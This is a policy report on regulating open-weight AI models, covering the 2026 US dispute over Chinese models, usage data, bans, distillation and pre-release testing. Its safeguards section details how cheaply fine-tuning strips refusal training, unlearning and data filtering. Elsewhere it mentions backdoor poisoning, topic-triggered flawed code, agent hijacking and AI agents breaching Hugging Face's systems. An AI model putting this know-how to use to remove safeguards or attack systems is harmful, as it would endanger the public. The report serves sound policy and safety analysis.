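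A government can either influence the developer of an open-weight model before release or regulate the intermediaries that people use afterwards. These intermediaries include repositories such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, cloud companies that run models for paying customers, and businesses that build products on them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export law can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

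Intermediaries such as cloud companies matter because the largest open models need several data-centre chips to run, and most businesses would rather rent those than buy them. Controls on these companies do not reach smaller models that people run themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points to Ollama and LM Studio, free programs that run compressed models on an ordinary computer, where no cloud company can monitor their use. Open models also spread in modified versions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

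### The dispute of July 2026

Until 2026, American rules placed few restrictions on published weights. The success of Chinese models and suspicion about how their developers had made them created pressure to change this. In April, a White House science policy memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the capabilities of American models, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. On 22 July, the White House science director said that Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, may have run a covert platform for distilling American models.

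Several restrictions were then under discussion. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table". Tech Policy Press reports that some officials also suggested export controls.

The industry replied with two letters. The first, on 22 July, came from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The second, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", followed on 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, according to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, and the number of signatories eventually passed 230.

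The list of signatories does not reliably show what the companies wanted. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, whose low prices hurt both companies. Many of the other signatories had a commercial interest in openness. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them.

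According to the same *New York Times* report, the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds rather than ban all Chinese models. The Decoder thought the security concern might become valid in time, but that Kimi K3's results on cyber tests did not yet justify it.

### The case for open weights

One economic argument for open-weight models is that they keep prices low. Any company with servers can offer one to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Nearly half of the founders who answered a Y Combinator survey used open-weight models in their products. If the government barred these founders from using Chinese models, their foreign competitors could still use them. Gomes adds that many countries have no realistic alternative to open models. He cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and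 30 of those offered the processors that AI needs. A hospital or ministry elsewhere can still download a small model and adapt it to the local language.

Open weights also let outside researchers test a model as often as they like without asking its developer. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws if the request mentioned a topic such as Tibet, even when the topic had nothing to do with the task. But researchers cannot tell from the weights what the developer trained the model on. Anthropic and AISI showed that 250 poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, and the Manhattan Institute thinks that checking a model for one may be impossible. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted any backdoors.

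Hugging Face provides the best example of defensive use. When autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work on the company's own servers with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Vetted access might also have solved the problem, but only if the company had applied before the attack, which a small business is unlikely to have done.

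### The case for holding weights back

If a developer wrongly withholds a model, it can publish the model a month later and the public loses a month of access, but it cannot correct the mistake of wrongly publishing one. Anthropic responded to the jailbreak of Fable 5 with a new classifier that covered every user at once, whereas Moonshot has no way to add one to the copies of Kimi K3 that other people hold. The inability to correct a release matters more because users keep discovering what a model can do for months afterward.

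Safeguards give little protection once a model's weights are released. Gomes cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. He objects that hosted models have the same weakness. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The objection is only partly right, because OpenAI can inspect the examples customers send or close the service.

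Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also argues that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Someone who fears the next dangerous capability might see slower investment as an advantage.

One argument for restricting open-weight releases is that they cannot be reversed. This argument is strongest for capabilities that no open model yet has. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another denies attackers almost nothing and gives users less choice. This comparison has to be made separately for each capability, because a model that writes software about as well as existing open models may be far better than them at attacking it.

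### The November report and the usage figures

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China began investigating American use of Chinese models in April, when they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They added the delivery company DoorDash in July and published the results on 20 November (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

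All three companies were using Chinese models. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere had built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash had deployed several Chinese model families. The companies told the committees they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees concluded that Chinese models are widely used across the economy and that the United States has no open alternative that is competitive on price and performance.

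Uren (2026) reports that 60 per cent of token requests from the United States on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A similar figure from July counts only Chinese models, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The August figure includes American and other open models, so the Chinese share that month must have been lower than 60 per cent.

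Neither figure describes the whole American market. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* warns that OpenRouter's data omits many businesses that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would make the Chinese share look too high. The committees stress that the data also omits companies that run open models on their own servers, which would make the share look too low. Nobody knows which omission is larger.

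Tokens also differ greatly in price. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports both token volume and spending, using data from Vercel, which runs a similar routing service.

| What the figure covers | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, Chinese open-weight models | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | Manhattan Institute |
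| OpenRouter tokens, Chinese developers | April 2026 | over 45% | Manhattan Institute |
| OpenRouter tokens of US companies, Chinese models | July 2026 | about 60% | eWeek |
| OpenRouter requests from the US, all open-weight models | August 2026 | 60% | Uren |
| Vercel tokens, all open-weight models | August 2026 | 56% | TechCentral.ie |
| Vercel spending, all open-weight models | August 2026 | 14% | TechCentral.ie |

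On Vercel's figures, closed models accounted for 86 per cent of spending but 44 per cent of tokens, so their average token cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open model. Anthropic alone took 64 per cent of the spending. Businesses seem to be sending large volumes of routine work to cheap open models while paying far more for closed ones. "Dependence" may be too strong a word for their use of open models, since a company that chose a model for its price can switch when a cheaper one appears.

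The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They think models will be harder to remove because companies adapt and rename them inside other products. The comparison overstates the danger in one respect, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing decides, so the leverage lies mostly in future versions. The chairmen see signs of such leverage in new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and in reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

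The chairmen's foreword says that in September an American developer, which it does not name, reported that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that a six-month American lead in cybersecurity can no longer be assumed. But five months is within the range that AISI had already measured, so the larger change is in what a downloaded model can now do. The chairmen also cite reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the breaches alone don't show that the attacker needed open weights.

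### What the government has adopted

The measures adopted since July are much narrower than those under discussion then. A Department of Homeland Security order that became public in October bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by 15 October the government had neither put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a general policy on it. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Commerce Department's November rule restricts access to chips but does not restrict published models.

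The committees want to go further and ban all Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and end federal cybersecurity grants that pay for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

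### Banning use

A ban on using an open-weight model works through organisations that legal penalties could hurt. Amazon and Microsoft could stop hosting a named model within days, Hugging Face could delete its page, and business users such as DoorDash would switch to another model. Criminals who already have the weights would keep using them, as would anyone beyond the reach of American courts.

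Such a ban therefore helps with dangers that come from trusting a model, but does little to stop people who misuse one on purpose. The evidence for the first danger is fairly good. CAISI found in 2025 that attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on American ones. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. Those results support keeping the models out of government systems, but they give less support to a ban across the economy, because a business can check the code and limit what the model may do. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

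The law would also have to define the banned model. A host can recognise an exact copy by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The hash stays the same if the file is renamed but changes if even one weight is altered. A few minutes of fine-tuning would therefore produce a legal version if the ban covered only exact copies, while a ban on every derivative would reach American products such as Cursor's coding model. In an Atlantic Council essay, J.P. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

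Restrictions on a developer can also fail to stop its models from spreading. Zhipu is on the US Entity List but still published what US government testers called the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The listing may have made it harder for Zhipu to get chips, but it does not stop Americans from downloading the model.

Gomes expects broad restrictions to lead people to hide their use. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner that he cites, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those employees were mostly using convenient public services, so the figure may be weak evidence about large models that need a server. It does suggest that a ban would control a company's official products better than it would control what its staff use.

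### Testing before release

A mandatory risk test would come at the last point when someone can still decide against releasing a model. Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

The test for an open-weight model would have to be harder than one for a hosted model. Testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so they should fine-tune the model to remove them before measuring what it can do. They should then compare the result with the best models already available to see how much the release would add. A margin for error is also sensible, because attackers will have better tools in a year and the developer will not be able to patch the copies.

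The rule would bind developers within the government's reach, such as Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab. Uren thinks their open models are not as good as the Chinese ones. If he is right, a domestic rule would miss the stronger models. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A short test would burden developers much less than a shutdown, but a slow or unpredictable test could have a similar effect.

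The US government can extend the test to foreign models by requiring American cloud companies to host only models that have passed. This would not stop downloads, but it would give Chinese developers that want American business customers a reason to submit their models. Officials can also test foreign models after they are public, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's. That is too late to prevent release, but the results can help defenders know what to expect.

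People who modify a model after release are harder to regulate. Gomes notes that European guidelines impose a provider's duties on them only if the modification is significant. Fine-tuning that removes the safeguards takes so little computing that it would probably not count as significant, although it may be the most dangerous change anyone makes.

American laboratories want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, laboratories using the safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are currently voluntary and irregular.

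The exchange is attractive because each side gets something the other controls. But the published models would have to be good enough to attract users away from Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and no threat to the laboratories' own business. The Manhattan Institute itself calls the range of models that meet these conditions narrow. It may be wider than it looks, since a model could beat its Chinese competitors at ordinary office work without matching their skill at cyberattacks. The schedule is more doubtful, because if a model fails its evaluation, either the laboratory misses the date or the evaluators come under pressure to pass it. A laboratory that values secrecy more than cooperation could also decline the exchange.

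### Limiting distillation

A developer that distils a hosted model needs a very large number of its answers, and the most useful answers include the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Providers forbid distillation in their terms and close accounts they catch doing it. The committees say that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to get around these limits and generate millions of exchanges.

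Anthropic tightened its defences against copying in October. Zhou describes stronger isolation between older and newer models, and a function called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. Such measures make copying harder, but they can also inconvenience honest customers, some of whom edit conversations to save money or remove private information.

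The law on distillation is less settled than the accusations suggest. The Atlantic Council essay points out that "distillation" covers any training on another model's outputs, including legal cases such as a developer training one of its own models on the answers of another. The government can already prosecute the clearer offences, which are fraud in obtaining accounts and, in some cases, theft of trade secrets.

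It is uncertain how much distillation shortens the open-weight lag. The committees find that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the Select Committee on China in April that shortages of money, talent and chips increasingly force China to compete by illegitimate means. Kyle Chan's testimony for the same hearing described original engineering by Chinese laboratories. Moonshot, for example, built a version of Kimi K2 that works with weights stored in only four bits each, which makes it much cheaper to run. Both accounts can be true, and neither quantifies distillation's effect on the lag.

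The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The House Committee on Homeland Security summarised the White House statement of 22 July more cautiously, as a claim that Moonshot "may have" run a covert distillation platform. Fable 5 was public from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. By 24 July, when K3 was already at the centre of the debate in Washington, people without special access had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four weeks. That is enough time to collect answers for the last stages of training, but hardly enough to build a large model from scratch. Moonshot may also have used older Claude models.

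Measuring the effect directly would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the distilled answers and one without. Only the Chinese laboratories could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result. American companies can count suspicious accounts and requests, but they can't observe what the answers contributed to training. K3 is weak at the hardest cyber tasks, which hosted models tend to refuse. Heavy distillation could explain this weakness, but so could Moonshot having put its effort into other skills.

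If we generously assume that distillation has halved the lag and that better defences could stop distillation completely, a four-month lag would become eight months. The extra four months would help someone repairing software but would be of little use to someone who needs several years to prepare for an epidemic.

The committees also recommend giving American open-weight developers lawful access to frontier models for training, which in practice means legal distillation. Uren thinks this is one of their best ideas and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it. Such access would probably produce better American open models, but it would also put frontier capabilities into files that nobody can recall once released. The case for testing before release would therefore apply fully to the models the programme paid for.

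### The encryption precedent

Opponents of restriction often compare open models to encryption, which the US government tried to control for decades. During the Cold War it treated encryption equipment as a weapon and required a licence to export it. These controls were practical while strong encryption needed special hardware from a few manufacturers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published public-key cryptography, a way for people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. The following year an employee of the National Security Agency warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break export law, but researchers continued to publish it.

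By the early 1990s any personal computer could run strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules treated books differently from disks. Readers abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

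American companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad usually had to weaken it by using 40-bit keys, which allow 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days with roughly 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The American standard for domestic use had 56-bit keys, which allow 65,536 times as many possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Cheap computing had made strong encryption widely available and the exportable version easy to break, and foreign companies were willing to sell stronger products. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a review, and it stopped requiring a licence for published source code.

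The comparison with encryption fits open weights well once a model is public, since a government cannot recall Kimi K3 any more than it could recall PGP. It fits less well before release. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description in a few weeks, but someone with a complete description of a frontier model would still need tens of thousands of chips to train it. Controls on chips and large training runs therefore have a practical target, which encryption controls no longer had by 1991.

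Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it. Its spread made wiretapping harder for the police, but it secured online shopping and hospital records, and one person's encryption rarely endangers a stranger. A model that finds software flaws helps anyone who runs it, whether they want to repair a bank's systems or steal from the bank. The history of encryption therefore shows that controls on published software tend to fail, but not that people will welcome the failure.

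Models also become outdated faster than ciphers. A sound cipher can protect its users for decades, while a business that downloads a model will probably want a better one within a year. A government that can influence the next release therefore still has some leverage over those users, which it never had over users of the encryption program PGP.

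## Safeguards built into the model

Anthropic ended the Fable 5 dispute by adding a classifier on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model has no server between the user and the model, so any restriction has to be part of the file that people download and withstand their changes to it. People can quickly remove refusals. Since 2025 researchers have had more success with models that never learned the dangerous subject, although teaching it to them afterwards still takes few resources.

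### Who can switch a safeguard off

The provider of a hosted model can add checks around it. An input classifier, trained on many examples of harmful and harmless requests, scores how likely each new request is to be harmful. If the score is too high, the server refuses the request and the main model never answers it. An output classifier scores the answer in the same way before the user gets it. The provider can also check accounts, by asking customers to prove who they are and looking for suspicious patterns across their requests. Only the provider can switch the classifiers off, but customers may still find a way past them. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that such jailbreaks are often easy to find.

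A developer can publish its classifiers with an open-weight model, and a company that wants to run the model responsibly may well use them. Anyone else can leave them out, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this trivial.

In refusal training, the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining, which adjusts the weights to make refusal more likely. The knowledge needed to answer remains in the model, so a short course of fine-tuning that rewards compliance brings the answers back. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

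Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. When a model processes a text, each layer turns the words into lists of numbers, which later layers use to predict what comes next. One common unlearning method adjusts the weights so that texts on the dangerous subject produce numbers close to a random pattern, while ordinary texts produce the same numbers as before. A related method, circuit breaking, makes the numbers for dangerous texts unrelated to the original ones. In both cases, the numbers no longer give later layers usable information about the subject.

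Developers can filter the data before training, removing documents about a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. Someone who downloads the model would have to teach it the subject, because there is no safeguard to switch off.

### Why unlearning did not last

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if removing it takes a lot of further training. For several years they tried to make unlearning tamper-resistant, for example by simulating an attacker during training and adjusting the model until the attack failed. Papers on these methods often reported that a model had withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Other teams then attacked the same methods and removed the safeguards with much less training. Casper and colleagues put the longest that any method withstood outside attack at several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights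 after a small batch of text. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

This is probably because training a finished model changes it only superficially. The training seems to add new behaviour while leaving the model's existing abilities intact, and further training can remove that behaviour. A company can do this by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

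Differences in testing also contributed to the conflicting results. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduced the first common benchmark for tamper resistance, earlier studies had used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. This made it hard to check claims that one method was more resistant than another.

### Training models that never learned the subject

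In *Deep Ignorance*, the main experiment on data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the data and which safeguards they added later. To avoid working with real weapons information, the researchers measured knowledge with a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

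Their filter used a list of specialist terms that another AI model had extracted from about 24,000 biology papers. The strict version discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the loss there to about 5 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

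When the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous subject. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but it failed quickly when the model was fine-tuned, even on unrelated encyclopedia articles. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject, more than ten times what the unlearning methods withstood.

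Filtering training data, however thoroughly, does not stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, it answered about as readily as an unfiltered one. A model connected to a search engine could find such texts itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could read the page without the model's help, so the model adds little. This is persuasive when one abstract answers the question, but less so when a strong model can combine fifty papers and explain where an experiment went wrong. A model with little knowledge of biology might also search badly, as human novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model mostly stopped it from using the supplied information, but no combination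 of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Filtering also works only for some capabilities, and seems to suit those that depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic, perhaps because insulting someone takes no special knowledge. In computer security, the knowledge that helps an attacker exploit a flaw also helps a defender repair it, and Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate the two as an unsolved question. The capability behind the Fable 5 order is therefore one of the least promising targets for filtering.

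### Larger and tougher tests in 2026

Rathi and Radford filtered individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, so a useful article could stay in the training data without its dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about 30 times less. Both factors grew with model size, and commercial models are much larger than any in these experiments.

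*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method puts knowledge of each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, into a separate small module during training. The developer can then delete a module and get a model much like one trained on filtered data. A single training run yields a full version for vetted customers and a reduced one for everyone else, and the developer could publish the reduced version while withholding the modules. The researchers tested the method only against an attacker with about half a million tokens of text, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the removed knowledge.

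Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of restoring abilities lost through data filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of them work at AISI, as did several members of the *Deep Ignorance* team. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters to predict the properties of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but left them about as good at others. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins, even the largest regained almost all of its lost performance for $47 to $79 of rented computing.

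They also estimate that one fine-tuning run of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text. The University of Oxford's announcement of that study quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim now looks too strong. The paper itself was more careful and conceded that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

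In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo. At regular intervals during training, they gave the model some of the removed medical documents and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 20 times as much medical text to bring this model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data as they needed for a model trained with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, starting at three times as much text for the smallest model.

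A factor of 20 sounds like a strong defence until one works out what it costs. The attack took 2.09 million tokens. By the formula for training compute given earlier, that is

6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP,

or about half a minute on one H100 at 40 per cent use. Without the extra suppression it would take less than two seconds. The table puts the three studies on one scale, at $4 for an hour of H100 time in all but the first row, where the estimate assumes $5 for an hour on a newer chip.

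| Safeguard | Largest model (parameters) | Fine-tuning | Computing cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of biology text | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | about $50 | O'Brien and colleagues; cost from Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion | up to about 1.4 billion tokens | $47 to $79 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Filtering of medical text | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens | under 1 cent | Glarou and Jaggi |
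| Filtering plus suppression | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens | about 4 cents | Glarou and Jaggi |

The rows are not a ranking, because they cover different models and tests. A small model has little medical knowledge to recover, and matching another model's predictions of medical text is a different test from answering questions about pathogens. The costs leave out the attacker's time and the work of collecting data. None of these costs would stop a determined person with suitable data and some training in machine learning.

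Larger models will probably cost more to restore. In the protein experiments, the cost rose at least threefold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost around $8,000. That model would be 100 times larger than any the researchers tested, so the true figure could be very different.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

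Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tested how dangerous the model could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The hypothetical attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

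The team first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in computer security, using practice challenges. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

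In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about level with o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1. In computer security the extra training made little difference, and the model failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the testers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model had not reached High capability in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

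The team gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so the comparison with other open models probably understated how dangerous those models could become and overstated how much danger the release added. The estimate of gpt-oss's own danger is less reliable, because the training dataset was small and incomplete and the team didn't try teaching the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it did bring in outside testers and reviewers.

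OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is much weaker than trying to remove a subject altogether, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

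Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported a test of this kind before release.

### Requiring a tested cost of removal

Users can change an open-weight model's behaviour in minutes. Instead of requiring such a model to refuse dangerous requests, a regulator could require evidence of how much it costs to make the model dangerous. Independent testers would receive the full weights, suitable data and a fixed budget, and would report how capable the model became as they spent more. The developer could publish the model if it stayed below a set level of capability until the budget ran out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) already treats testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release. It would also cover other alterations, such as merging the model with another one.

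Outsiders should test the safeguards, because developers' claims of tamper resistance have often failed when other teams examined them. Even a good test gives only an upper limit on the resources needed to remove a safeguard, since someone may later find an easier method. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators still struggle to measure how robust safeguards are.

The budget should reflect the most capable attacker who might share the result, because people can copy an altered model as easily as the original. If one group spends $100,000 to remove a safeguard and posts the new weights, anyone else can download the altered model for free.

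None of the filters tested so far would be likely to withstand an attack with a budget like OpenAI's. OpenAI's own refusal training did not withstand one either, and gpt-oss passed because it was not very dangerous without that training. For now, a strict removal standard would mainly limit how capable an open-weight model may be in certain fields. Developers could fairly complain that they would get little credit for good safeguards, but the standard would at least give them a reason to build better ones, which a promise of refusal does not.

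The strongest argument for giving filtering more credit is that data is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology questions and papers from a larger collection, which also covered other fields and had cost more than $200,000 to make. They think that good data for fine-tuning could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and that truly dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. If so, computing is a small part of the attacker's costs. Filtering failed in the protein experiments because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. However, the models did not become good at a viral family just by learning about others, so a government could make filtering more durable by restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses. Testers should report the costs of computing, data and expertise separately, because a regulator can influence the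 supply of data much more easily than the price of a rented chip.

### Why the cost falls

Suppose that removing a model's safeguard costs *R*, including data and labour, and that getting the same capability from some other open model costs *U*. An attacker will choose the cheaper route, so the safeguard imposes a cost of only

*C* = min(*R*, *U*).

*R* falls as computing and training methods improve. A regulator that wants removal to cost at least *M* after *T* years has to demand a higher figure on the day of release,

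*R*₀ = *M* × *k*^*T*,

where *k* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, and methods become three times as efficient each year, *k* is about 4.2. To keep the cost above $100,000 for two years, the regulator would have to require about $1.8 million at release. If methods improve tenfold a year, the requirement is $20 million. These rates come from studies of how developers train whole models, and fine-tuning may improve faster or slower. Data may get cheaper too. OpenAI used o3 to produce some of the biology exercises for its test, work that would otherwise have needed experts.

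*U* can fall much more suddenly. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model without filtering, the attacker can download that one instead, and the first developer's safeguard no longer protects anyone, however well it resists tampering. Kimi K3, which helped testers with cyberattacks without refusing, already has this effect for the attacks it can carry out. Like any domestic release test, a removal standard cannot bind the strongest Chinese developers.

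Rival releases are also a problem for any rule that counts only the danger a new model adds to what people can already download. The US standards agency NIST has called for attention to this marginal risk, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Measuring it is sensible, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could make open weights very dangerous without any one release appearing to add much risk. A regulator can prevent this by also setting an absolute limit, at least until a foreign model passes it.

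## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

A government can also leave the AI model unregulated and control something else a misuser would need. However good a model's advice on biology becomes, anyone who wanted to make a dangerous pathogen would still need physical materials and the ability to use them. One such material is synthetic DNA. A customer sends a specialised company a sequence written in the four letters of the genetic code, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Companies also make RNA, a related molecule, to order, and rules usually cover both as "nucleic acids".

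A DNA synthesis company can screen an order whether the customer used a hosted model, a jailbreak, an open-weight model whose developer never filtered its training data, or no AI at all. Screening becomes more important as more people become able to do everything else needed to cause harm, so it helps to know how far AI has already lowered the skill barrier.

### Whether AI has lowered the skill barrier

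*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, conducted in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups received safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the laboratory work or told them which materials to use.

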